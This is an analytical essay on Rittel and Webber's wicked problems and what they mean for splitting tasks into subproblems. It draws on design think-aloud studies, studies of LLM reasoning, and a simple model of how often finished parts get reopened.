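Rittel and Webber described a problem as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. To close the gap, people look for its cause, but the cause is usually another problem. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of moral decay, permissiveness, lack of opportunity, wealth or poverty. An analyst can't determine from the problem itself at which level to stop. Acting becomes harder at higher levels, but working at lower ones increases the risk of treating only symptoms. Rittel and Webber advised settling the problem at as high a level as possible.

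Their reason was that success at a low level can make things worse higher up. Suppose an organisation computerises one of its administrative procedures. The procedure becomes cheaper and easier to run, but the organisation becomes harder to reform, because changes now cost more and the people who control the information have gained power they may not want to give up. The procedure would pass any reasonable check of its own quality, and someone checking only the procedure would have no reason to look for harm to the rest of the organisation.

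Rittel and Webber also thought that people in an organisation tend to see problems at a level below their own. A police chief, asked about the problems of the police, will probably request better hardware. If they were right, a manager who divides a problem by asking each department about its part will get a list of subproblems that leaves out the larger ones. They offered no data for this, though it fits Simon's observation from Milwaukee that people identify with the goals of their own unit.

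Rittel and Webber also believed that no decisive test could settle which explanation of a wicked problem is right, and that people mostly choose the one that suits what they already want to do. One person blames street crime on too few police and another on too many. Suppose the city hires more officers, arrests go up, and offences keep rising, but slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters of the policy can point to the arrests. If critics point to the offences, supporters can say that crime would otherwise have risen even faster, that criminals moved in from elsewhere, or that it is too early to tell.

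### Who gets to judge

A disagreement about values underlies many of these examples. Rittel and Webber wrote that what one group counts as a solution creates a problem for another. A freeway that saves commuters twenty minutes may take away other people's homes. Rittel and Webber saw no theory that could determine which distribution of benefits was best, and no neutral measure of the welfare of a very diverse society. Handing the decision to experts would not help much, because experts also have their own ideas of what is good and become participants in the political conflict.

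Only the third of the ten properties states this directly, which makes it easy to overlook. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, argue that three dilemmas at the end of the 1973 paper are more fundamental than the list. The dilemmas are that people cannot agree on a single theory of the societal good, that better planning methods cannot remove wickedness, and that the demand for equality conflicts with the variety of groups and values in society. Google Scholar listed more than 15,000 references to the 1973 paper, but Pesch and Vermaas had not come across any that explicitly discussed these dilemmas, though they admit they did not check them all.

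If they are right, most later writers adopted the list but left out much of the argument behind it. This affects how one reads the other properties. The lack of a test for solutions, for instance, can mean that nobody knows what a freeway will do, or that people know but still disagree about whether to build it.

### Do subproblems shift?

Perhaps the most important question for decomposition is whether solving one subproblem changes the others. Several of Rittel and Webber's ten properties imply that it does, though none is explicit about it. If the relevant facts depend on the solution under consideration, a new idea for a solution changes what each solver needs to know. If every repair creates new wicked problems, the list of subproblems grows while people work through it. And if removing a cause exposes a higher-level problem, people may find that they solved the wrong subproblem. Before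 listing the properties, Rittel and Webber describe society as a network of systems in which the outputs of one become the inputs of another, so an action at one point can cause worse trouble elsewhere.

Some subproblems change because the planners now understand the task differently, and others because somebody has acted and changed the situation itself. A team can reverse the first kind of change by going back to an earlier draft, but that does not reverse the second kind.

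Conklin's later book *Dialogue Mapping* explicitly defines wicked problems as those that people do not really understand until they have formulated a solution. Its opening chapter, *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (CogNexus Institute, 2001), adds the idea of fragmentation. The people involved may hold incompatible assumptions about the problem without realising it, each believing that their own understanding is complete and shared by everyone. Twenty solvers could then finish parts of twenty slightly different problems, and discover this only when somebody tried to put the parts together. Conklin's remedy is shared understanding and shared commitment. This is a difficulty for factored cognition, whose main attraction is that a solver does not need to understand the larger problem.

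The computer scientist Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, goes further and makes decomposition part of the contrast between tame and wicked problems. On her account, people can decompose tame problems and evaluate the results against fixed goals. In wicked problems, interventions change the system's behaviour, and people cannot tell from how the components perform how the whole will turn out. Her example is software that helps rangers catch poachers. Better detection may lead poachers to move elsewhere or become more violent, and heavier surveillance may lose the rangers the cooperation of local people. A team that improved only detection could meet its target and still leave the reserve worse off.

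These statements clarify the point but do not show how common such shifts are. Showing that requires observations of people at work or a model of how subproblems interact.

### What unlimited knowledge would remove

Simon thought ill-structured problems might differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge could be relevant. Rittel and Webber agreed that planners know too little, but they also blamed plural values, open systems and irreversible actions. One way to compare the two accounts is to ask which of Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems would remain if a planner knew every consequence of every possible action for every person and could compute without limit.

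Several of these properties would more or less disappear. This planner would know whether a new city differs from San Francisco in some way that would ruin a copy of its subway, so uniqueness would do no harm. The planner could say what would have happened to street crime without the extra police, which would settle most disputes about explanations. The planner would not have to wait for the waves of consequences to run out. Freeways would still be irreversible, but this would matter much less, because the planner could foresee mistakes and avoid them.

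Other properties would partly survive. The planner could list every measure against street crime, including some that Rittel and Webber mentioned for effect, such as shooting all criminals or giving thieves free loot. Knowing exactly how much each measure would reduce crime would not settle which ones are permissible. The planner would have the complete inventory of solutions that a definitive formulation requires, but would still have to say how things ought to be. The planner could search until no better plan remained, if people agreed on what "better" meant.

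Knowing what everyone wants does not supply that meaning either. Suppose that three equally large groups must choose a freeway route along the river, over the hill or through the park, and rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | River | Hill | Park |
| Shopkeepers | Hill | Park | River |
| Residents | Park | River | Hill |

Of the three groups, two prefer the river to the hill, two prefer the hill to the park, and two prefer the park to the river. Whichever route the planner picks, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. A different rule could break it, for example one that accounts for how strongly people feel, but the choice of rule would then decide who wins. Rittel and Webber argued that none of the parties has the power to impose a rule on the others.

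So knowledge would remove much more of the list than Rittel and Webber's tone suggests, and to that extent Simon's account covers their cases as well. It would mainly leave the third property and the parts of the others that depend on values. Real disputes usually involve disagreements about both facts and values. People who disagree about a freeway often hold different beliefs about traffic and noise, and better forecasts can bring them closer together. A more capable solver, human or machine, can help with that, but it cannot make the residents accept a majority's decision to demolish their homes.

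### Churchman's objection to taming a part

*Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), an editorial in *Management Science*, used the term "wicked" six years before Rittel and Webber's paper. It reported on a seminar in which Rittel had proposed the term. Churchman was mainly concerned about his own profession, operations research, which uses mathematical models to advise managers. Its usual method was to find a rational solution for one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably the manager. Churchman said that the problem could still do harm after this treatment, but would no longer give any warning.

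C. West Churchman argued that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole. A partial solution may deceive people into thinking the whole problem is under control, and he considered it especially wrong to make people think that something dangerous is safe.

Taken literally, the principle forbids most useful work. A doctor who vaccinates children in a slum has dealt with one part of poverty and left the rest, and hardly anyone would call this wrong. Churchman expected management scientists to find the principle ridiculous, since their teachers had told them to take on only feasible problems. He answered that none of those teachers could say what "feasible" means, because defining it is also a wicked problem. The answer is witty, but it does not show that the doctor should stop vaccinating.

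Churchman's second answer is better. A management scientist might avoid the charge of deception by telling the manager that most of the problem remains unsolved. Churchman doubted that saying so would be enough, because an elaborate model, a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the work is done. He ended by withdrawing the reprimand and asking how far the profession is responsible for making managers understand what it has left out.

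The weak point is the step from "may deceive" to "is wrong". The doctor who vaccinates deceives nobody and does not make the rest of the problem worse. A more defensible principle is that whoever solves part of a problem should clearly tell the person responsible for the whole what that part leaves out. Rittel and Webber took a similarly moderate position, objecting to treating a wicked problem as if it were tame or taming it too early. In a decomposed project, a hundred pieces that have each passed a check can mislead people in the same way as Churchman's computer program. The record of checks therefore also needs to include what nobody was asked to check.

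### A false picture of science?

Many scholars now think that the concept does more harm than good. Turnbull and Hoppe, in *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), reject it on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that the policy sciences already had better ways of describing public problems before Rittel and Webber, and propose instead to describe problems by higher and lower degrees of "problematicity", which depend on the political distance between the people who inquire into a problem. According to the literature review *Wicked problems* (2020), they also object that Rittel and Webber wrongly treated wicked and tame problems as fundamentally different classes, and so exaggerated the difference between the social and the natural sciences.

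The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos agree in *The wicked, wicked problems*, published by the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They say that Rittel and Webber equated science with a simplified version of engineering in which every problem has a clear definition and a list of possible solutions. Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and test. One is how to model equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet will eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The answer to this seemingly technical question has large moral and political consequences, and disagreements between modellers take on some of the complexity of social problems.

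Simon's paper supports this criticism, although he was writing about something else. Rittel and Webber said that the "tool chest" of permitted operations in mathematics is explicit. Mathematics does differ from street crime in having explicit rules for checking a proof, but Simon's discussion of theorem proving showed that the ways of finding one are not explicit.

Arrhenius and Roussos also object to Rittel and Webber's claim that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". They point to Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who won the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. In a typical experiment, researchers introduce a measure in some randomly chosen villages and compare them with other villages. This lets them directly test the excuse that things would have been even worse without the measure. Such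 experiments also show that not every trial is a one-shot operation on a whole society.

This is strong evidence against the 1973 paper's general pessimism, and it concerns the paper's own leading example. Field experiments are a form of decomposition, since each answers one narrow question about poverty separately. They work less well for measures that cannot be confined to a few villages, such as a national tax or a freeway. Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. An experiment can establish that one programme raises incomes and another raises school attendance, but a government that can afford only one still has to decide whether income or attendance matters more.

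### Too broad or nearly empty

Arrhenius and Roussos's second objection is to the list itself, which they call a hodgepodge of truisms, general remarks about decisions and confused points. On a broad reading of the criteria, all societal problems are wicked, and on a narrow reading almost none are. For example, Rittel and Webber's seventh property is that every wicked problem is essentially unique, because there always *might* be a further difference of overriding importance. But there might be such a difference between any two problems, including this month's invoice and last month's. If the difference has to actually exist, many policy problems no longer qualify, because solutions from elsewhere often work tolerably well.

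The term has become more popular despite its vagueness. According to *Wicked problems*, fewer than ten papers a year in the Scopus database mentioned it between 1973 and 2001, but more than 200 a year did by 2017. The reviewers read 55 papers closely and found many different meanings, as well as many uses that were more rhetorical than analytical. They cite several critics, including the political scientist B. Guy Peters in 2017, who say that people call a problem wicked to attract attention and money or to excuse their failure to deal with it. Others worry that the label discourages people from trying. The reviewers chose their sample partly for variety, so it shows the range of uses but is not a reliable guide to how common each one is.

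Peters and Tarpey tested the concept more directly in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019) by surveying policy experts, who saw few, if any, policy problems as having all the attributes of wicked problems. This counts against Rittel and Webber's claim that nearly all public policy issues are wicked. But the survey measured perceptions, and experts may underestimate the difficulty of problems they are used to. A problem also doesn't need all the attributes to resist decomposition, since even a clearly formulated problem can do so if its parts keep changing. Peters and Tarpey conclude that individual attributes can help people understand a problem and design a response, even if the category as a whole does not sort problems well.

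In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head (2017) examined disputes over climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, in all of which scientific knowledge plays a central part. They concluded that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information decision-makers have, and that more information is unlikely to be enough to resolve such problems. The cases support the view that knowledge and agreement are separate matters. However, three famous controversies cannot show how often information settles a dispute, because the disputes that it settled never became famous.

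The two findings are consistent if few problems have all ten properties but many have some of them. If so, people should ask in which respects a problem is wicked, and how badly, rather than whether it is wicked. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* instead argues that "wicked" and "tame" refer to types of difficulty rather than degrees, and that they describe how people perceive and respond to a problem more than the problem itself. That may be right about the concept's origins, but someone deciding whether to divide a task still needs to know how much trouble to expect.

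### Grading a problem

Pérez-Ortiz proposes two ways to describe wickedness as a matter of degree. The first is to count how many of Rittel and Webber's properties a problem has, with a higher count calling for a more thorough response. The second, which she takes from Hisschemöller and Hoppe, uses one scale for how well people understand the causes and another for how far they agree on the goals.

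Her examples show why the second approach is more useful. Turning a wind farm's turbines to produce as much energy as possible is easy on both scales. Most people share the goal of restoring a coral reef, but nobody can reliably predict how the species will interact in a changing climate. Cameras that watch for poachers use well-understood technology, but they cause conflict because they also record local people. AI-driven farming is difficult on both scales because its long-term effects on soils and markets are unclear, and smallholders and large agricultural companies want different things.

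Simply counting properties would hide the difference between the reef and the cameras. It would also count closely related properties twice and give a minor one as much weight as a fatal one. The two scales separate what more knowledge could improve from what it could not, but they leave out whether a part stays solved and whether a trial can be reversed. Five questions cover these gaps and keep the parts of the original list that matter most for decomposition:

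1. Is the formulation stable? It is if work on the solution rarely changes the statement of the problem.
2. Is there an agreed test? There is if people can say beforehand what result would count as success, and can carry out the test in time to act on it.
3. Do solved parts stay solved? They do if finishing one part seldom forces anyone to reopen another.
4. Can trials be undone? They can if a failed attempt costs little and leaves the problem roughly as it was.
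5. Do the judges agree? They do if the people entitled to judge the result would rank the main alternatives in a similar way, or accept somebody's authority to decide.

The answers are matters of judgement, and reasonable people could move some of the following by one grade:

| Question | Invoice | House | Coral reef | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formulation stable? | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
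| Is there an agreed test? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Do solved parts stay solved? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Can trials be undone? | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Do the judges agree? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |

The house rates fairly well on trials because the architect makes most mistakes on paper, and on agreement because there is usually one client. The reef has a reasonable test, the recovery of its species, but the result may take decades. The freeway gets a "partly" for the test because engineers can test its bridges and measure travel times, even though the groups along the route disagree about whether to build it.

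Adding up the answers would be misleading, because each "no" calls for a different response. If solved parts do not stay solved, the people working on them need to keep talking to one another and return to finished pieces. If trials are irreversible, it may be worth building models or running small pilots first. If the judges disagree, dividing the work more finely helps very little. Even if the engineers designed every bridge and junction of the freeway correctly, the city would still need a way of choosing the route that the residents, shopkeepers and commuters would all accept.

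## Problem statements that depend on the solution being tried

People divide a problem based on how it is stated at the time. If work on the solution later changes that statement, people can solve every part correctly and still have solved the wrong problem. This is the practical danger in Rittel and Webber's first property of wicked problems, that they have no definitive formulation.

### How a candidate solution changes the list of parts

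A problem statement that serves every solver must contain the facts and requirements needed to build and judge every solution that anyone might try. Adding up a thousand-line invoice meets this condition because every method uses the same lines. In many other problems, the facts and requirements differ from one solution to the next. The author of the statement then writes down the requirements of the solution they have in mind, often without noticing, and divides the work accordingly. As the work goes on, a requirement may turn up that belongs to none of the parts.

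Suppose a clinic has 200 appointments a week, and patients miss 20 of them without warning. The manager decides that patients are forgetting their appointments and that the clinic should text them the day before. The work has three parts: collecting the mobile numbers, writing the message, and setting up a program to send it. Three people can do these separately, and the manager can check each result.

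The reminders cut the number of patients who miss appointments without warning from 20 a week to 8. Of the other 12, 2 now attend and 10 reply the evening before that they aren't coming. The clinic can't fill those 10 slots overnight, so 18 slots a week still go unused. The clinic needed patients to fill the doctors' time, but nobody had written this down, because a slot missed without warning couldn't be offered to anyone else. The clinic now also needs a waiting list, a rule for who gets a free slot and someone to read the replies. The finished sending program has to change too, so that reminders go out several days earlier.

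If the manager had asked a receptionist to phone the patients instead, the problem would have had different parts. The receptionist could take cancellations during the calls, so nobody would need to process replies, but the clinic would have to find staff time for the calls.

A careful manager might have foreseen all of this, so the example doesn't show that a complete statement is impossible. But writing one means thinking through the solutions first, which is much of the work that was supposed to be divided up. Other requirements are harder to foresee because people form them only when they see a proposal. A patient may have no opinion about text messages until one from a fertility clinic appears on their phone where others can see it.

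Conklin's CogNexus Institute chapter gives a larger example in which a marketing department asks for a car that protects people better in side impacts. Engineers can strengthen the doors, but this doubles the doors' cost and adds weight, which affects the fuel consumption, suspension and brakes. The company then has to ask what price to charge, how much customers care about side impacts, and eventually whether to build the car at all. A team assigned only the doors could do its job well without learning that these questions had come up.

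### Soviet farms, lifts and a post office

Voss and colleagues (1983), in *Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences*, asked people how they would raise poor crop yields if they were in charge of Soviet agriculture. Students tended to list separate causes and offer a remedy for each. Specialists on the Soviet Union spent more time on the history of the problem and on why earlier remedies had failed, and often traced several difficulties to one underlying cause. The students divided the problem sooner, but probably chose worse divisions. Chemists answered more like the students than like the specialists, which suggests that the difference came from knowledge of the subject rather than general scientific training. Nobody could test the proposals on a real farm, so the study is better evidence of how experts formulate a problem than of whether their solutions would have worked.

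Conklin relies mainly on a study from the 1980s by Raymonde Guindon at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium. Experienced designers who had never worked on lifts planned a lift control system for an office building from a one-page problem statement, thinking aloud as they worked. They kept jumping between the requirements and details such as which processors to use, and they were still revising their understanding of the problem late in the session. Under the textbook method, which software engineers call the "waterfall", they would have finished analysing the requirements before designing anything.

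Conklin paraphrases one such train of thought. Idle lifts should return to the ground floor, but one lift there is enough, so the others could spread out over the building. However, somebody has to vacuum them regularly, so perhaps a switch should bring them all down. But what would that switch do in an emergency? The need to clean the lifts became relevant to the control system only after the designer thought of leaving them on different floors.

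Conklin concludes that in virtually any kind of problem solving, people can understand the problem only by creating possible solutions. The study is too narrow to support that. His chapter plots the path of a single designer, and it describes the participants as designers of integrated circuits, whereas Guindon describes software designers. The participants were also new to lifts, and someone who had already designed twenty lift systems would probably have known about the vacuuming. Conklin partly concedes this when he calls the jumping a picture of learning and the waterfall a picture of "already knowing". A formulation can therefore be unstable for one solver and stable for another, as Simon would have expected.

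Goel and Pirolli's protocols, some of which Reed used to support Simon, help explain why designers can change a problem when puzzle solvers cannot. The two researchers examined twelve sessions with professional designers and four with puzzle solvers. Goel's (1992) *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* reports figures from three of the design sessions and two of the puzzle sessions. The puzzle was to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. Anyone can check the answer, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, in a minute.

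Goel's explanation is that the rules of a puzzle define the task. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess. A designer has to respect the laws of nature, but these leave most of a design open, and the other constraints are mostly social or economic and therefore negotiable. If an architect persuades a client who asked for a new house to renovate the old one, or even to live in a tree in the local park, it would be odd to say the architect had stopped designing.

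The participants' reasoning fits this explanation. The puzzle solvers reached 41% of their statements by explicit deduction, compared with only 1.3% for the designers. Deduction is most useful when the premises don't change, and the designers could still change many of theirs.

Counting the connections a designer makes between modules can miss others that matter. The architect who designed a post office divided it into 34 modules and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them (7.4%). One puzzle solver treated the six columns of the sum as modules and made 6 of the 30 possible connections (20%). By this measure, the parts of the design were less tightly connected, which would favor decomposition. But the measure includes only the connections the architect chose to consider, and Goel stresses that designers have considerable freedom to ignore others. For example, the connection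 between the queue and the front door matters to the post office's customers even if the architect ignores it.

### Nine designers and the litter on Dutch trains

*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) provides the most detailed evidence that a problem and its solution develop together. Nine industrial designers, each with 5 to 20 years of experience, had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, thinking aloud as they worked. When they asked about a topic, such as production techniques or a survey of passengers, the researchers gave them a prepared information sheet on it. The sheets were somewhat vague and inconsistent, as information in a real project would be.

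None of the nine designers treated the assignment as fixed. In the 26th minute, one of them thought of replacing the litter bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether this was still within the assignment. He then realised that the train's toilets were already a waste system, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He made changing this an additional goal, began designing a container that would suck in and compress all the litter, and asked to discuss his interpretation of the assignment with the railway. The toilets became part of the litter problem because he had thought of a hole in the floor.

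Another designer's task grew and then shrank. In the 20th minute he noticed that the assignment mentioned a litter "system", which seemed to include getting the litter off the train. Later he kept the existing method of emptying the bins and, short of time, dropped the idea of building a bin into the seat. The list of parts depended on how much time he had left as well as on what the train needed.

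Dorst and Cross describe this process with co-evolution, a model that Maher, Poon and Boulanger proposed in 1996. A designer finds some structure in part of the problem and uses it to develop part of a solution. The partial solution then changes the designer's view of the problem, and so on until the two match. For example, the designers read in different places in the information sheets that newspapers made up 40% of the contents of the bins, that cleaners complained about collecting them and that the railway was considering recycling. They connected these facts and decided to keep the newspapers separate. They then redefined the problem around this idea, checked whether it fitted their earlier ideas and modified the solution.

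The newspapers are also evidence against the more extreme versions of this view. All nine designers had the same central idea, which each thought was original, and so had all 21 students in an earlier study that used the same assignment. Dorst, by contrast, later argued that two architects with the same client will soon be working on different problems. A project manager who had read the sheets could probably have made newspapers a separate part at the start, but would have had more trouble saying where that part belonged. Some designers added a newspaper holder to the bin, and one put a rack at the end of each passenger compartment.

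Five design teachers rated the results from 1 to 10. The designer who wanted to change the toilets scored highest for creativity (7.6) and second-highest overall (6.6). The designer who had cut back his task scored highest overall (7.0). So a good design can follow from enlarging the problem or from reducing it. Over all nine designs, the correlation between creativity and overall quality was only 0.32, but it rises to about 0.8 without one design that the judges found creative but poor. The correlation is weak evidence about designers in general because one person's design changes it so much.

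Think-aloud studies of this size can show that skilled people revise problem statements and roughly how they do it, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The participants worked on open-ended assignments that researchers had written for the purpose, and people don't say everything they think. None of the studies made the comparison that matters most for decomposition, between a group of designers allowed to change the assignment and a group held to the original statement. Competent designers clearly do revise problem statements, but we don't know how forbidding this would affect their results.

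### Do language models formulate before they solve?

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on a much larger scale in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They analysed 192,212 reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. Sixteen text models produced 169,552 of these, and the rest involved audio or images. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked where each trace contained any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or dividing a problem. To compare the models directly with people, the researchers gave 30 problems to 15 of the text models and to participants recruited online, who produced 1,346 usable think-aloud transcripts.

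Their main finding about formulation is that models most often started working towards an answer straight away, while successful traces began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. In problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of the traces opened with step-by-step reasoning from the given facts, the most common opening. The researchers conclude that models often skip formulating the problem.

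The evidence for this is weakest for the problems where formulation matters most. The study's main examples are diagnosis problems, which it classes as only moderately ill structured, and algorithmic problems, which are well structured. It does class the case analyses among the 30 shared problems as ill structured, and it reports the order in which models usually reason through them. Neither this typical sequence nor the models' successful one includes step-by-step reasoning from the facts, and in both the models identify relevant features early.

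Starting on a solution early isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the lift designers did it too. What happens afterwards may matter more. Kargupta and colleagues scored each element from 0 to 2, adjusted for the length of the trace, and compared simple story problems with case analyses:

| Element of reasoning | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
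| Checking individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Judging overall progress | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Reformulating the problem | +0.46 | +0.48 |

Models reformulated more on the less structured problems, by about as much as people did. But on those problems they attended much less to their goals and to whether the work was going well, while people changed little in either respect. This would make a model less likely to notice that the clinic's reminders had left the slots empty. The comparison is limited because the people spoke while the models wrote, and because the problems required no expertise. Most of the human answers also failed the study's test of correctness, so these people are not a substitute for professional designers.

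The researchers then tried to improve the models' reasoning by turning the sequence of elements most associated with success on each type of problem into written instructions, which they put in front of the problem. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each of 11 types. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, mostly from dilemmas (18.8 points) and case analyses (8.4 points). The gain on design problems was 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.6, so it could easily be chance.

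The five weakest models lost 3.6 points on average across all problem types, but their average on ill-structured problems barely changed. Individual models varied widely, and three small ones, including one from the middle group, lost 11 to 21 points on ill-structured problems. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan while solving a problem is too demanding for such models.

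"Accuracy" has an unusual meaning here because dilemmas have no answer key. If a problem had a known answer, GPT-4.1 compared the model's response with it. Otherwise, GPT-4.1 compared the response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted it as correct if it judged it at least as good. A gain of 18.8 points on dilemmas therefore means that GPT-4.1 more often rated the model's response at least as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The score doesn't measure whether the people affected by a dilemma would accept the proposed resolution.

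Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the instructions, which were 1,215 words long for dilemmas. A model that followed them might organise its answer more like Claude's and do better in the comparison without understanding the dilemma any better.

The choice of problems may also have exaggerated the effects. The researchers aimed to give each model equal numbers of problems that it had originally got right and wrong. When answering such a set again, a strong model will tend to get more than half right and a weak model less than half, even without guidance. Comparing the guided answers with fresh unguided ones, rather than with the original answers, would correct for this.

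Even if the gains are real, they may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the models that received the instructions. The largest of those had 70 billion parameters. Stronger models benefited more in this study, but a model that already formulates problems well would have less to gain.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when they don't have the whole problem statement at the start. They cut complete instructions for tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. On average, the 15 models performed 39% worse than when they received the full instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did nearly as well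 as with the original instruction, so the change of wording explains little of the drop. In the multi-turn conversations, the models tended to guess the missing requirements, propose a complete solution too early and then rely on it too much.

The designers on the train project also made early guesses, but they were willing to drop them. The man who thought of building a bin into the seat gave up the idea when he saw that he wouldn't have time. A model that keeps its first answer misses the main benefit of trying out a solution, which is learning what else the problem requires.

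The experiment is still easier than the clinic's problem in one important way, because all the requirements existed before the conversation began and the simulated user could supply them. At the clinic, nobody knew the missing requirement until ten patients' replies revealed it. An AI model given only the task of writing the reminder might notice that patients would want to answer it. Somebody would then have to tell a person who could change the list of parts. But if the manager has made the task self-contained, so that the model needs to know only the message's length and tone, the model has little reason to mention that patients would want to answer.

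## Subproblems that change while others are being solved

The clinic's reminder program met its specification, but the manager had to reopen this finished part when patients' replies came in. Reopening a few parts only takes some extra time. But if each solution undoes enough of the others, the project stops getting closer to completion.

### Three reasons to return to a finished part

Sometimes people divide a problem without accounting for a known interaction between its parts, as the clerk did with the discount on bolts and the architect did with the sheathing and the heating. This can happen even in a well-structured problem, and a better division or a message between two solvers fixes it.

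People discover other interactions only when they work on a solution, which is how Guindon's designer found that the lifts would need vacuuming. A manager dividing up the problem could hardly have allowed for this, because the difficulty doesn't arise if all the lifts return to the ground floor.

A partial result can also lead people to revise the goal, as it did for the designer who added the train's toilets to his assignment. If a colleague had already finished a good litter bin, the project might no longer have needed it, even though the colleague had made no mistake and overlooked no interaction.

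Only discovered interactions and revised goals are unique to ill-structured problems. From the outside they look much like omitted interactions, because people return to finished work in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Better planning can deal with an omitted interaction. A discovered interaction requires people to keep talking while they work, and a revised goal requires someone with the authority to change the assignment.

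Real projects can suffer from more than one of these at once. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes an account of how Intel developed its Itanium processor with a team of up to 500 people, divided into groups that each designed one module of the chip. When an engineer first fitted the modules together in mid-1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. The engineers presumably knew that the modules had to share one piece of silicon, so this looks like a known interaction that the division into modules had handled badly. Intel eventually solved the problem with a new manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor.

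The engineers then made small changes to speed up the slowest signals, and many of these disrupted the timing in other modules. A change to one module could affect the work of several hundred people. The engineers knew that timing mattered, but which modules would interfere with each other depended on designs that did not exist when the groups divided the work.

### A model of reopening

A small model, with invented numbers rather than estimates from a real project, shows how reopening adds up. Suppose that solving one open part closes it but also, with probability *p*, reopens each of the *c* parts already closed. Each solution then reopens *pc* parts on average, so the expected net progress is 1 − *pc*.

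With *p* = 0.05, the first solve brings the project one part closer to completion, because there is nothing to reopen. Once ten parts are closed, the average gain per solve is half a part. At *c* = 1/*p*, or 20 closed parts, the average gain is zero.

A project of ten parts therefore takes about 13 solves on average, and a project of twenty takes about 52. The twenty-part project still finishes because it needs only one lucky run of solves that reopen few parts. In a project of forty parts, the number of closed parts climbs to about twenty, then fluctuates, mostly between 14 and 26, and in practice never reaches forty.

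Now suppose that these are three ways of dividing the same project, so that each of the twenty parts takes half as much work as each of the ten. The table measures the total work in tenths of the project, and adds some cases in which smaller parts interact less:

| Number of parts | Probability *p* | Average number of solves | Total work, in tenths of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 | 13 |
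| 20 | 0.05 | 52 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.05 | Stalls | No limit |
| 20 | 0.025 | 27 | 14 |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 55 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 23 | 11 |

If *p* stays the same, dividing the project into twenty parts instead of ten doubles the work, and dividing it into forty prevents it from finishing. If *p* halves whenever the number of parts doubles, the total work hardly changes, and the smaller parts are easier to assign and check. If *p* falls faster than that, dividing the project further reduces the work.

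How *p* changes depends on where people split the problem. Splitting a part removes no interactions, but it turns some of those inside the part into interactions between parts, so the two halves of a closely connected part will keep reopening each other. Splitting a part that was really two unrelated jobs does no harm.

In the model, every part can disturb every other, which is unrealistic for a large project. If each part affects only seven others, solving one reopens at most 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 parts on average, so the project makes progress whether it has 40 parts or 4,000. The number of parts each one affects then matters more than the total number of parts.

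The model is also pessimistic because it assumes that people learn nothing from the first attempt. A second heating design usually takes less time than the first, and *p* probably falls once the main decisions have settled. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that somebody notices every part that needs reopening.

### Projects that go round in circles

In the model, people solve one part at a time and know the current state of all the others. But in many engineering projects, teams work in parallel with outdated information. *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier, 2003) models a project whose teams design separate components that must work together as a system.

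Loch, Mihm and Huchzermeier found that even simple components produce a "rugged landscape" if they depend on one another, so a design can be better than all similar designs and still be much worse than a very different one. They also worked out when the system's performance swings up and down instead of settling, and when the project drifts towards a poor design. In *Concurrent Engineering and Design Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (2003), they link the difficulty to companies doing more activities in parallel to finish sooner.

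An invented example shows how such swings can arise. Two teams are designing the two halves of a device that is 20 grams over its weight limit. Each team sees the total and removes 20 grams from its own half. The device is now 20 grams under the limit, so each team adds 20 grams back, and the device is overweight again. With three teams, the same behaviour makes the device 40 grams too light, then 80 grams too heavy, then 160 grams too light. If only one team had acted, its first correction would have been enough. This is a tame problem, because everyone knew the limit and it never changed.

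The remedies Mihm and his co-authors propose include dividing the system into more independent modules, communicating immediately and exchanging preliminary information. In the example, it would help if each team announced what it planned to remove before removing it. Immediate communication and exchanges of preliminary information are hard to combine with self-contained subproblems, so factored cognition depends heavily on dividing the problem well.

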